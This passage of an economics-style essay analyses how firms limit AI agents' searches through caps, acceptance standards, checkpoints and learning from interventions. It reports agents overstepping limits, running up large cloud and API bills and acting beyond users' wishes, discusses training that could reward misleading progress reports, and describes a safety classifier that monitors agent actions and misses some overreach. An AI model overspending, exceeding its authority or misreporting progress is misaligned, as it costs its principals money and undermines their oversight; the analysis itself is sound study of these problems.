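Another assumption of these models is that an agent's reports serve its own aims, so an agent that wants to continue will hide any reason to stop. Language models don't seem to do this consistently. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5's behavior was biased toward stopping late, but the model still reported that its search results were useless. An economic agent with the same bias would have called them promising. If a model reports honestly, the firm can ask for its judgment and make the stopping decision itself, and could do better than under any arrangement in the table.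 This could change if developers trained models to get longer runs approved, because that training would reward misleading reports.

The advantage of keeping authority also depends on the principal having time to listen. In Grenadier and colleagues' model, the principal hears from the agent at every moment and can act at once. A firm with hundreds of agents can't do this, but it doesn't need to if the agent is late-biased. It can let the agent end the run itself and take over only at hour 15, with the same outcome as if someone had listened throughout. Delegation adds nothing in the model because listening takes no time or effort there, so a firm with busy staff has a reason to delegate that the model leaves out.

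Occasional checks can also help. Grenadier and colleagues add a chance that the principal discovers the agent's information independently. The principal then sometimes acts at the best time without advice, and the agent recommends acting sooner than it otherwise would because it has less to gain by delaying.

But the power to interrupt can also hurt the principal. *Delegation of learning from multiple sources of information* (Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova, 2025) models an expert who chooses between two sources, each of which can prove one of two possibilities. The principal sees what the expert learns but can't tell it which source to use. If the principal can step in and decide at any time, it avoids long delays, but the expert may respond by choosing a source that is less useful to the principal. The principal is sometimes better off giving up the right to interrupt when their interests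 are close, but that right only helps when their interests are far apart. The agent in Grenadier and colleagues' model can't respond by choosing a less useful source because it has nothing left to learn.

Both effects require an agent that anticipates what its principal will do. A model with no memory of earlier runs and no information about when the firm checks may not adjust to the checks. The firm would then get the direct benefit of checking without any change in the agent's behavior, good or bad.

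Finally, economists take the agent's bias as given because an employer can't rewrite an employee's preferences. A developer can retrain a model, but removing its bias isn't always an improvement, so the question of authority may remain. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) shows that a principal can do better with an agent whose views differ somewhat from its own, because an agent that is less sure of the answer may gather more information before deciding.

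Biases can also offset each other. Suppose the agent counts each query as costing only 0.5, but also underestimates the saving from each future quote by 10. The first error raises its threshold to 90 and the second brings it back to 80, so it stops where the firm wants. If the developer corrected only the second error, the agent would hold out for 90 and the firm would lose 5 per search.

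## Limits a principal can set: caps, acceptance standards and requests for more

A firm whose agent stops searching too late or too soon may be unable to retrain it, and the agent may ignore an instruction to stop at 80. The firm can still limit the search from outside by capping the number of queries, announcing which results it will accept, or making the agent ask before it continues. These limits require the firm to know different things and correct different mistakes.

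### How much a cap recovers

Suppose the agent in the quote example keeps searching until it finds a saving of at least 90, and each query costs the firm 2. Without a limit, the firm nets 75 on average, compared with 80 under the best threshold. The firm now caps the search at *N* queries.

Each quote has a 90% chance of falling short of 90, so the agent reaches the cap empty-handed with probability 0.9^*N*. The firm then takes the best of *N* quotes that all lie between 0 and 90, which saves 90*N*/(*N* + 1) on average. Letting the agent continue from there would be worth 75 to the firm, the same as a new search. The firm's average payoff with the cap is therefore

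75 + 0.9^*N* × (90*N*/(*N* + 1) − 75).

| Cap on queries | Chance that the cap ends the search | Average best saving when it does | Firm's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 67.5 | 69.5 |
| 5 | 59% | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 7 | 48% | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| 10 | 35% | 81.8 | 77.4 |
| 15 | 21% | 84.4 | 76.9 |
| 20 | 12% | 85.7 | 76.3 |
| None | 0% | – | 75.0 |

The best cap is ten queries, twice the average number that an agent with the right threshold needs. A firm that capped the search at the average of five would gain nothing.

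The best cap recovers only about half of the 5 that the firm loses to the agent's bias, because a cap limits the number of queries regardless of what they find. Most of the remaining loss, about 1.8, comes from searches in which the agent finds a saving between 80 and 90 and keeps looking. The other 0.8 comes from the 11% of searches in which all ten quotes fall below 80, which the cap ends although the firm would want them to continue.

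To find the best cap, the firm has to know the cost of a query, the odds of each saving and how late its agent tends to stop. A rough estimate of how late the agent stops may be enough. If the agent's threshold were 80, a cap of ten would cost the firm only 0.8 per search, so the cap is worth setting if there is at least a one-in-four chance that the threshold is 90. Caps are most valuable against an agent that never stops, because the firm's losses would otherwise have no limit. With a cap of ten, the firm still nets 70.9 from such an agent. A cap can't help with an agent that stops too soon.

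### Caps in practice

Besides the session caps and token countdowns described earlier, Anthropic, like OpenAI, offers effort settings that make a model reason more or less. A lower setting usually makes a run cheaper but does not cap its cost.

These controls don't cover external spending, which is harder to cap, partly because billing data may arrive late. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) explains that billing data at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) can be up to 24 hours old. A customer can set a budget that triggers an action when spending passes a limit, but AWS checks the budget against this old data, so the action may come a day after the money is spent.

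This delay mattered in May 2026, when someone gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a network run by hobbyists, but set no spending limit. The agent rented five machines with 48 processors each, then repeatedly ran its setup instructions, which duplicated the whole system. The operator found out a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30, and concluded that "next time a better agent is needed." AWS later cut the bill to $1,894. Members of the DN42 community estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

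A block on large machines would have worked even with the same agent, although a better agent might have rented smaller ones anyway. AWS customers can block an account from renting expensive types of machine, so that the agent's request fails. They can also get an alert within minutes whenever the account rents a machine. To set such a block, the principal has to know which actions the task requires, but this is often easier than predicting the bill.

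A budget alert does not cap spending. Tom's Hardware reports that a Google Cloud customer with a $7 budget woke up to a bill of about $18,000 after an attacker sent about 60,000 requests through the customer's account. Google had already charged A$10,000 by the time the alert arrived. Although this case did not involve an agent, an agent can spend money just as fast.

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's security business, describes a case with a larger bill, which Churchill (2026) retells in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A financial company had an agent correct anomalies in its ledger. The agent came across a corrupted entry, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It kept trying to fix the problem and made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.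 At roughly $3.30 a call, a cap of 200 calls would have limited the bill to about $700. Churchill infers that nobody had set a ceiling and points out that spending alerts would have come too late.

Sometimes the principal removes an existing limit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, describes a weekend of coding by Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio. A prepaid balance works as a cap because the agent has to stop when the money runs out, but Jenkins had set his to refill automatically by $1,000 each time. He noticed the charge at dinner. Many Maxio employees have limits and need approval to exceed them, but Jenkins had none.

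Such cases reach the press because the bills are surprising, so they don't show how common runaway spending is. A survey gives a better idea of how many firms are exposed to it. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports how 107 enterprises told the technology publication VentureBeat they control what their agents spend:

- 30% rely on caps or throttling built into the platforms they use.
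- 25% have built their own software to intercept runaway agents.
- About 25% send some of the work to cheaper models.
- 21% only review spending afterwards.

Companies that only review spending afterwards can't halt an agent's spending as it happens. The true share of companies that can't do so could be higher, because a cheaper model lowers the cost of each step without stopping a run. Among companies with at least 10,000 employees, 18% only reviewed spending afterwards, compared with 23% of smaller companies. In a survey of this size, that difference could easily be due to chance.

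### Announcing what is good enough

A principal can also limit a search by saying in advance which results it will accept. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, asked how much a principal loses when it delegates a search to an agent with different interests and has only this form of control.

In the main model, the agent examines *n* candidates, drawn at random from a known distribution, and proposes one. Each candidate has one value for the principal and possibly a different value for the agent. The principal sees only the proposal and can accept or reject it, but can't pay the agent. If the principal announces a minimum standard, the agent proposes its favorite candidate among those that meet it.

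Suppose the agent collects ten quotes and prefers some suppliers for reasons unrelated to price. If the firm accepts anything, the proposed quote saves 50 on average. If the firm accepts only savings of at least 73, at least one quote qualifies 96% of the time, and the firm saves 82.8 on average, counting failed searches as zero. The firm would save 90.9 on average if it chose the best of the ten quotes itself.

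The standard helps even more if the agent always prefers the smallest saving. Without a standard, this agent would save the firm only 9.1 on average. With a standard of 77, it would save the firm 78.3. (All these figures are before the cost of the ten queries, which is 20 in every case.)

Kleinberg and Kleinberg proved that a suitable standard gives the principal at least half of what it would get by searching for itself, however badly the agent's interests conflict with its own. The proof relies on a prophet inequality. A gambler sees a series of prizes one at a time and must either take the current one and stop or lose it for good. A prophet, who knows all the prizes in advance, takes the largest. The gambler can win at least half as much as the prophet on average by taking the first prize above a well-chosen threshold.

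The principal is in a similar position to the gambler, because it chooses the threshold but not which of the qualifying candidates it receives. If ties are impossible, the principal can set a standard *θ* that at least one of the *n* candidates has a 50% chance of meeting. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The best candidate is worth at most *θ* plus the total amount by which all the candidates exceed *θ*.
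2. Half the time, at least one candidate qualifies, and the principal gets at least *θ*. This contributes at least *θ*/2 on average.
3. If only one candidate qualifies, the agent has to propose it. Whatever one candidate is worth, there is at least a 50% chance that none of the others qualifies. The principal therefore also receives at least half of the total excess on average.
4. Together, these amounts are at least half of the value of the best candidate.

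An acceptance standard can't, in general, guarantee a principal more than half of what it would gain by choosing for itself. Suppose nearly every quote saves a firm 10, but one in a thousand saves 1,000, and the agent avoids the suppliers that offer the large saving. With ten quotes, a firm that chose for itself would save about 19.9 on average. If it accepts any quote from this agent, it saves about 10. If it accepts only quotes that save 1,000, it usually gets nothing and saves about 10 on average.

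The guarantee rises to 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, if the agent's preferences are unrelated to the principal's and ties are impossible. It rises to about 74.5% if the principal can also see how much the agent values its proposal and sets a higher standard for proposals the agent values highly.

To set the basic standard, the principal has to know how its own values are distributed and how many candidates the agent examines, but not what the agent wants. Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that knowing the agent's effort therefore matters more than knowing its interests. This suits firms that use AI agents, because software can count queries exactly, while an agent's preferences are hard to discover.

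The firm must also stick to its standard. If the standard is a saving of 73 and the best quote saves only 70, the firm will be tempted to accept the quote. An agent that expected the firm to accept it would have no reason to respect the standard.

So far the agent always examines ten quotes. If it chooses when to stop, an acceptance standard corrects a bias toward stopping early. An agent that counts each query as costing 8 would accept a saving of 60, but if the firm accepts only 80 or more, the agent has to keep searching until it finds such a saving. The firm then nets the full 80. The standard has no effect on an agent that already accepts only 90 or more.

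### When looking costs money

In a second model by Kleinberg and Kleinberg, the principal and agent know the options in advance, but the agent must pay to learn whether each one is feasible. The principal can again secure at least half of what it would get by searching alone, but its acceptance standard now has to depend on each option's value, the cost of checking it and its chance of being feasible.

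This result depends on each option having only two outcomes. In *Delegated Pandora's Box*, Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel (2022) studied delegated versions of Weitzman's problem in which an option can have many outcomes. They found that when both sides bear the search costs, no standard can guarantee the principal any fixed share of what it could get alone.

The "free-agent" model is closer to the case of an AI agent, because the principal pays for the whole search. Its example is a firm that pays for every interview a recruitment agency arranges. Here too, no fixed share is guaranteed unless searching costs less when the agent does it than when the principal does.

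In the quote example, suppose there are 50 suppliers and the agent wants the largest possible saving but pays nothing for queries. It will query all 50, which costs the firm 100, as much as the best possible quote could save. An acceptance standard of 80 affects which quotes the firm accepts but not how many the agent requests. The firm could accept quotes only from a short list of suppliers, but this works much like a cap.

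Bechtel and colleagues found that the guarantee holds again if the principal can decide in advance how much of each option's cost the agent bears. A firm might pay for queries to promising suppliers and charge the agent for queries to other suppliers. Such charges would affect a recruitment agency's choices but might not affect a language model's.

These results also assume that the agent can't invent a find, that both sides know the odds, and that one option's result doesn't help predict another's. A firm can check a quote by contacting the supplier, but an agent's claim that software has no remaining faults would be harder to check.

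### Standards that fall

A demanding standard can also make an agent give up. Suppose an agent counts each query as costing 32 and values the savings as much as the firm does. Under a standard of 80, a query has a 20% chance of finding an acceptable saving, which averages 90, so the agent values the query at 18 and quits. If the firm lowers its standard to 60, the chance rises to 40% and the average acceptable saving falls to 80, so a query is worth 32, just enough to keep the agent searching. The firm then nets 75 on average, compared with nothing if the agent quits.

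In this example, the agent's prospects never change, so one lower standard is enough. If poor results make success look less likely, the standard may have to fall during the search. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) studies this problem with a regulator that decides whether to approve a drug and a company that runs the trials. Both see the results, which are noisy evidence of whether the drug works. Testing costs the company more than it costs the regulator, and the company wants approval sooner. The company can abandon the trials at any time, and the regulator can't pay it to continue.

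A regulator that ran drug trials itself would approve a drug if the evidence rose to one fixed level and reject it if the evidence fell to another. When the company runs the trials, this rule is no longer the best one, because a company with poor early results might quit while the regulator still wanted to learn more. The regulator should start with a fixed approval threshold and lower it only when the company is about to quit. From then on, every new low in the evidence lowers the threshold by just enough to keep the company testing. The threshold doesn't rise again if the results improve. If the evidence becomes bad enough, the regulator lets the company quit.

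The regulator's falling standard resembles Simon's falling aspiration level, but the regulator lowers its standard to get more evidence, not because it has learned that the standard was unrealistic. As a result, it mistakenly approves more drugs after long trials than after short ones.

The company may also know more than the regulator about the drug's chances when the trials begin. The best rule can then include a fast track, which gives an optimistic company a lower approval threshold at first. If the evidence falls to a set level, the threshold jumps. A company that exaggerated its optimism would be more likely to face this increase, so it has less reason to exaggerate.

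McClellan assumes that the regulator keeps its promises and that the company can't hide its results. Both assumptions are plausible for drug regulators, which deal with many drugs over time and can require companies to register their trials in advance. The company's freedom to quit is less relevant to software agents, because a firm can restart an agent that gives up and has to lower its standard only if restarting doesn't work. But a business that sells agents' work can quit, so a firm that hires such a business is more like the regulator.

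### Making the agent ask

Unlike a cap or a standard, a checkpoint lets the firm respond to what a particular search has found, because the agent has to report its best quote and ask to continue.

Suppose the agent that holds out for 90 has to ask the firm after seven queries whether it can continue. If the firm says yes, it can't stop the agent later, so continuing is worth only 75 to the firm on average. The firm should therefore end the search if the best saving so far is above 75, instead of using its usual threshold of 80. The table compares this arrangement with a cap and a standard. If a search reaches the cap without meeting the standard, the firm takes the best quote so far.

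| Limit | Payoff if the agent holds out for 90 | Payoff if the agent accepts 60 | What the firm must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 75.0 | Nothing |
| Cap of ten queries | 77.4 | 74.9 | The cost of a query, the odds and roughly how late the agent stops |
| Standard of 80 | 75.0 | 80.0 | The cost of a query and the odds |
| Standard of 80 and cap of ten | 77.4 | 79.2 | The same as for the cap |
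| Checkpoint after seven queries, before the cost of reviewing | 78.0 | 75.0 | The best quote so far and what continuing is worth |

The late-biased agent reaches the checkpoint in 48% of searches. The checkpoint is better for the firm than no limit if each review costs less than about 6.4, but it is better than the best cap only if a review costs less than about 1.4, which is less than the price of one query. Having a person read and consider a report will often cost more than that. Reviews are more worthwhile when the stakes are higher or when the firm knows something about the particular search that the agent does not.

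The calculation also assumes that the reviewer pays attention. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its coding agent accept 93% of requests for permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve after many requests. In the quote example, the firm should approve only 28% of the requests it receives after seven queries. If it approved 93% of them, it would gain at most 0.5 per search from the checkpoint, instead of 3.

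Most commands a coding agent submits for approval are probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. How often people refuse the harmful ones would be a better test, but Anthropic doesn't report that figure. Requests for more budget may be harder to judge than requests to delete a file, because an agent can overestimate its progress and report that it is almost finished.

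Anthropic's "auto mode" lets a model do most of the approving. It allows routine actions automatically and sends riskier ones to a classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to approve something. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of a separate set of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

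In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as broader permission than it was. Software that approves budgets could make the same mistake, for example by treating a firm's approval of ten more queries as approval for another ten after that.

This design would need changes before it could decide when to end a search. Anthropic also hides the results of the agent's actions from the classifier, partly because those results may contain instructions planted by an attacker. The classifier usually doesn't need them, because whether an action is authorized depends mainly on what the user said. A controller for the quote search would have to see the quotes that have already arrived, because the decision to send another query depends on them. Most of the controllers in Ramp's experiments did little better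 than guessing, even though they could see the work so far.

Auto mode still sends a request to a person when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total. If nobody is available to respond, the run ends. People therefore see few requests, all from runs with repeated blocked actions, so they have more reason to read them carefully.

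## When past interventions reveal the principal's threshold

A firm that watches its agent's searches makes a decision about every quote, because letting the search continue is also a decision. An agent or its developer could infer the firm's threshold from these decisions, even if no one has written it down.

Past interventions can reveal the principal's threshold only if it is identifiable, meaning that enough data of this kind would determine it. Different thresholds must eventually lead to different decisions. If a firm that wants to stop at 80 and a firm that wants to stop at 95 would always leave the same record, no amount of that data can distinguish them.

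### Closing in on 80

Suppose the firm's threshold is 80. The agent doesn't know this and never stops by itself. The firm watches every quote and halts the search as soon as the best one reaches 80. Three searches might go like this:

| Search | Quotes in order, ending with the halt | Threshold according to this search | Threshold according to all searches so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 72, 55, 91 | Above 72, at most 91 | Above 72, at most 91 |
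| 2 | 63, 84 | Above 63, at most 84 | Above 72, at most 84 |
| 3 | 12, 78, 30, 95 | Above 78, at most 95 | Above 78, at most 84 |

Each halt gives an upper bound on the threshold, and each quote the firm tolerates gives a lower one. After nine searches, the bracket runs from about 77.5 to 82 on average:

1. The quote that triggers a halt is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 100. The lowest of nine such quotes averages 80 + 20/10 = 82.
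2. The firm tolerates four quotes per search on average, or 36 in nine searches. They are spread evenly between 0 and 80, so the highest of exactly 36 would average 80 × 36/37, or about 77.8.
3. The number of tolerated quotes varies, which lowers this slightly. After *k* searches, the lower bound averages very nearly 80 − 20/(*k* − 1), which is 77.5 for nine.

An agent that stopped at either value would cost the firm less than 0.15 per search, so nine searches are enough for most purposes.

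A firm that wants more certainty needs more data. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, studied an observer who sees only yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a doctor treats a patient for a possible heart attack. The doctor treats when the probability of a heart attack passes some threshold. To find that threshold to within *ε*, with a chance of at most *δ* of being wrong, the observer needs about

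ln(2/*δ*) / (*pε*)

decisions, where *p* measures how often cases fall near the threshold. They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In the quote example, *p* is 0.01 per unit of saving. For 95% confidence that the estimate is within 2 of the threshold, the agent needs about 184 quotes, or 37 searches.

Past interventions cannot identify the threshold precisely if no cases fall near it. Suppose every supplier would save the firm either 50 or 100, and the firm always tolerates 50 and always halts at 100. More cases of this kind will only confirm that the threshold lies between 50 and 100. This does no harm until a new supplier would save the firm 70, because past interventions don't show whether the firm would halt at that amount.

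### What the inference assumes

The argument for the bracket relies on six premises:

1. The threshold is the same in every search.
2. The firm is watching and reacts promptly.
3. The firm judges by something the agent can see.
4. The firm halts a search because it has passed the threshold.
5. The agent sometimes goes past the threshold.
6. The firm does not change its behavior because the agent is learning.

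Each of them can easily fail.

Suppose the cost of a query rises from 2 to 8, so the firm's threshold falls from 80 to 60. The firm then halts a search at 63, although it earlier let one continue at 78. No single threshold fits both decisions, so the agent can tell that something has changed. It is worse if the cost falls from 8 to 2, because an agent that has learned to stop at 60 will keep doing so, and its record will contain no evidence that the firm now wants 80.

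If the firm always reacts one query late, its halts still give correct upper bounds, because the best saving never falls. But in every search the agent will think the firm tolerated a saving above 80. After nine searches, the agent's lower bound will average 98 and its upper bound about 82, which is a contradiction. The agent could correct for this by ignoring the last quote or two before each halt. A firm that wasn't watching at all is harder to correct for, because the agent may not be able to tell neglect from approval.

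The firm may also judge by a number the agent doesn't have, such as the saving after freight. It might then let one search continue at a quoted saving of 85 and halt another at 78, for good reasons the agent cannot reconstruct.

People also step in for reasons other than a threshold. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. People took over after the robot had stopped making progress for a while, even though its current action was about as good, relative to the best one available, as when they didn't take over. A buyer with the same habit might halt a search after quotes of 64, 20, 51 and 33 because it seemed stuck. The agent would conclude that the threshold was at most 64, and stopping there would cost the firm about 3.6 per search.

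A halt also depends on what the firm expects the agent to do next. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats switching off a robot as a choice between "off" and doing nothing. By this reasoning, a halt shows only that the firm preferred ending the search to letting this agent continue. In the checkpoint example, the firm should end the search at any saving above 75, because it can't stop the agent later. So a halt at 76 would not mean that its threshold was 76 or less.

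Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, include the effort of stepping in. In their model of a person supervising a robot, the probability of an intervention is

Φ(value of the person's own action − expected value of the robot's action − effort),

where Φ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose each halt takes effort worth 9 to the firm, and the agent will stop by itself at 90. The firm then does best to halt only from about 85 upwards. If a halt takes effort worth 15 or more, the firm should never halt this agent. Its silence at 83 would mean only that a halt was not worth the trouble.

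Finally, a firm may change when it halts the agent in order to teach it. Suppose the agent stops at the lowest saving at which the firm has ever halted it. After one search, that saving is 90 on average. An impatient manager might halt the next search at 74 to lower the agent's stopping point faster. The agent would stop at 74 from then on.

### The agent that stops too soon

Unlike the other premises, the premise that the agent sometimes goes past the threshold is not needed for the bounds to be correct. If the agent never goes past it, though, there may be no upper bound.

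Suppose the agent accepts any saving of at least 60. The firm lets it keep searching after any saving below 60, and the agent ends each search before the firm has reason to halt it. A firm with a threshold of 60, 80 or 95 would leave the same record, so the threshold can't be inferred from halts. If the threshold is really 80, the firm loses 5 per search, as much as it would lose with an agent that held out for 90. A watchful firm would soon halt the agent that held out for 90, while the agent that accepts 60 appears to have a perfect record.

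This asymmetry also affects agents that learn. The next few halts will correct an estimate of the firm's threshold that is too high, but an estimate that is too low will persist because the agent stops before the firm can react. An agent that treated every halt as accurate evidence of the threshold would therefore drift toward the lowest saving at which anyone had ever halted a search.

The firm can remedy this by reviewing finished searches and sending the agent back when the result isn't good enough. If the firm rejects a saving of 72, its threshold must be above 72. Suppose the agent that accepts 60 shows the firm its result and, after each rejection, continues until it has a better one. Nine searches then narrow the threshold to between about 77.5 and 82, almost exactly the same range as before.

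The early agent can even take less of the firm's attention. With an agent that never stops, the firm has to look whenever the best quote improves, which happens 2.6 times per search on average. The early agent shows it only 1.7 results per search, because it doesn't report savings below 60. Earlier quotes stay open, so the firm loses only time by sending the agent back. But somebody has to read the results, because if the firm accepts them without checking, the agent will treat that as approval.

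### Silence as censored data

Many searches end without a halt, perhaps because the agent reaches a cap or a deadline. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a study closes before some patients have relapsed, because they don't know when those patients will relapse. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I* that such cases are "censored" and that survival analysis is a set of methods for using them.

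These methods suit the quote search if the best saving so far takes the place of time, since neither can go backwards. There are three kinds of censoring:

- Right censoring: a search reaches its cap at a saving of 72 while the firm is watching, so the threshold is somewhere above 72.
- Left censoring: the firm halts a search at its first quote, a saving of 91, so the threshold is 91 or anything below it.
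- Interval censoring: the firm tolerates 78 and halts at 84, so the threshold is between them.

*Regression models for interval censored data using parametric pseudo-observations* (Johansen, Lundbye-Christensen and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example of interval censoring. A wire in some implanted heart devices can wear through its insulation, which doctors may discover only by X-ray. The failure must have happened between the last clear examination and the first one that showed it. Researchers commonly simplify such data by using the date of discovery or the midpoint of the interval. Both shortcuts would mislead the agent. The saving at which the firm halts averages 90, and the midpoint between that saving and the best one it tolerated in the same search averages about 69.

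With a fixed threshold, the agent can simply combine the brackets. Survival analysis becomes more useful when decisions vary, for example because several buyers share the job. The standard method, named after Kaplan and Meier, multiplies the chances of getting past each point. Suppose savings rise in steps of ten, and 20 searches have reached 70. The buyers halt four of them there. Another six then run into a deadline, and ten reach 80, where the buyers halt five. The estimated chance that a buyer would let a search go past 80 is

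16/20 × 5/10 = 40%.

The agent would estimate 5/14 (36%) if it left out the six searches that ran into the deadline, and 11/20 (55%) if it assumed nobody would ever have halted them. The Kaplan–Meier method counts those six searches as evidence of tolerance at 70 and leaves them out after that.

Clark and colleagues warn that this is valid only if censoring is uninformative, meaning that cases that drop out have the same prospects as those that remain. A deadline set months ago probably meets this condition. An agent that stops whenever the buyer seems nearly satisfied does not, because the searches it ends are the ones the buyer was about to halt. Johansen and colleagues make a similar assumption about the timing of examinations, which holds for a firm that checks every Friday but not for one that checks when it suspects a search has run too long.

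A study also has to last long enough for some patients to relapse. An agent that always stops at 60 is like a study that ends before any do, and better statistics cannot make up for the missing data.

When the assumptions hold, a supervisor's silence is valuable because there is so much of it. Korkmaz and Bıyık trained simulated robots on both the interventions and the stretches without any. On four tasks, their method matched or beat five others given the same number of interventions. However, the simulated supervisors followed the paper's own model of when people intervene, so the results show how much a robot can learn from silence when its model of the supervisor is correct.

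### From the threshold to the costs behind it

An agent that has learned to stop at 80 can rely on that threshold only while conditions stay the same. The firm may have chosen 80 by weighing savings against a cost of 2 per query, or because it only ever needed to save 80, and its past interventions would look the same in either case. If the firm moves to a market where savings run from 0 to 200, the threshold should rise to about 172 under the first explanation but stay at 80 under the second.

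Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals or costs behind observed behavior. In *DO-IQS*, Kuchko (2025) applies it to stopping decisions and points out that many payoffs can explain the same decisions, but the set of situations in which the person would stop is unique. An agent that only has to copy the firm in familiar conditions can therefore learn when to stop without learning the firm's payoffs.

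Even this is difficult, because each search contains many decisions to continue and at most one to stop. To compensate, Kuchko trains the program repeatedly on the rare examples near the boundary between continuing and stopping. This helps the program use the data it has, but it doesn't add new decisions to learn from.

An observer can learn about the costs themselves by comparing the same person's decisions when different amounts are at stake. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020) set out what an observer can learn from such comparisons. They consider someone who gathers imperfect evidence at a cost, one piece at a time, then stops and makes a decision. The observer sees these decisions in at least two "environments", which differ in the cost of each possible decision but not in the cost or quality of the evidence.

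For example, a buyer checks whether suppliers are reliable by collecting references, then approves or rejects each supplier. Suppose half of all suppliers are reliable and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. For office supplies, the buyer collects two references on average and is wrong 20% of the time. For brake parts, the buyer collects six and is wrong 5% of the time. Let *L* be the cost of a mistake about office supplies, measured in references. If the buyer is choosing well, the approach used for office supplies must be at least as good there as the one used for brake parts:

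0.20*L* + 2 ≤ 0.05*L* + 6.

*L* is therefore at most 26.7. The same comparison for brake parts shows that a mistake there costs at least 26.7. Every value in each of these ranges explains the buyer's decisions equally well. With only one environment, there would be nothing to compare, and any *L* would fit.

More environments narrow the ranges. Suppose the buyer also checks suppliers of machine parts, collecting four references on average and making mistakes 10% of the time:

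| Part | References per supplier | Wrong decisions | Cost of a mistake, in references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office supplies | 2 | 20% | At most 20 |
| Machine parts | 4 | 10% | 20 to 40 |
| Brake parts | 6 | 5% | At least 40 |

The comparisons can also show that no costs would justify the buyer's behavior. If the buyer collected six references for brake parts and was still wrong 25% of the time, the approach used for office supplies would have led to fewer mistakes with less work.

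Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's theorem uses two sets of inequalities. The first requires that, whenever the person made a given decision, no other decision would have had a lower average cost. The second requires that the person could not have reduced the total cost by swapping strategies between environments. If some set of costs satisfies all the inequalities, the behavior is consistent with optimal stopping, and the estimate includes every such set. If none does, the behavior was not optimal. "Optimal" here means only that each strategy was at least as good as those the person used in the other environments.

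The observer can draw only a weak conclusion without knowing what evidence the person saw, how reliable it was or when the person stopped. For example, an observer who didn't know how many references the buyer collected could conclude only that a mistake about brake parts is at least as bad as one about office supplies.

The observer needs to know how common each possible truth is at the start, what the person decided, and what the truth turned out to be. The last requirement is a serious obstacle for an agent that learns from a firm, because a firm that rejects a supplier may never find out whether that supplier was reliable.

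The theorem also assumes unlimited data. With a limited number of cases, chance can make a good decision-maker look bad, or the reverse, so Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy bound the probability of each error. The bounds are tighter when there are more cases and when the data would have to change a lot to reverse the verdict. They apply only when there are enough cases, which was about 1,000 per environment in one simulation with 100 environments. They also cover only the verdict on whether the person stopped optimally, not the accuracy of the estimated costs.

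In the same simulation, the method also produced single estimates of the costs that were off by about 4%. This took ten million simulated trials, and the researchers found the method's best setting by comparing its estimates with the true costs, which a real observer would not know.

They also consider a search for a hidden object in several places. An observer can estimate how much effort each place takes to search, relative to the others, from how often the searcher looks there. But their searcher never gives up before finding the object. The method could therefore help explain why a programmer reads the logs before running the tests, but not when the programmer would decide that there is no bug.

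*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) restates the theorem and gives a simpler proof. The person's stopping rule determines how much evidence arrives but not what each piece shows. An observer can therefore treat all the evidence the person saw as a single piece, as if the person had bought one report of a certain quality and then decided. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean, two of the economists behind the experiment on students' search thresholds, solved this one-step problem in 2015.

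The restatement also makes the test easier to run. In the original general form, the observer had to check every group of two or more environments, and 100 environments have about 10³⁰ such groups. The observer now compares environments two at a time, which takes about 10,000 comparisons.

Krishnamurthy also warns that trivial answers can pass the test. If every decision costs the same and evidence is free, all the inequalities hold, whatever the person did. Almost any behavior might therefore pass when both the stakes and the cost of evidence are unknown. The usual solution is to require the inequalities to hold by some margin, but the analyst has to choose that margin.

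### What learning costs the principal

The firm has to watch the agent's searches while the agent learns the threshold. If the firm halts every search promptly, it doesn't pay for any unwanted queries, but it has to look at about 23 new best quotes over nine searches. With an agent that would otherwise hold out for 90, halting saves the firm 5 per search, so watching is worthwhile even in the short run if each look costs less than about 1.9. Once the agent has learned the threshold, the firm can stop watching and keep nearly all of the saving.

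If the firm reacts one query late, each search costs 2 more and improves the best saving by 0.67 on average. The firm therefore loses a net 1.33 per search, or 12 over nine searches.

The most useful overshoots also cost the firm the least. If the agent sends one more query when its best saving is 81, the firm loses only about 0.2 on average, and a halt there would almost settle where the threshold is. At 95, another query loses the firm about 1.9, and a halt shows only that the threshold is no higher than 95. An agent that suspects it has been stopping too soon should therefore go slightly past its current estimate and see whether the firm objects. It should do this only while someone is watching, because otherwise the firm takes the loss and the agent learns nothing.

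Asking the firm is usually even easier. With five yes-or-no questions, such as "Would you stop at a saving of 75?", the agent can narrow a threshold between 0 and 100 to a range about 3 wide, slightly better than it would average from nine searches. If the firm can calculate its threshold, it can tell the agent to stop at 80. It could also state its cost per query, which the agent could still use in a market with different savings.

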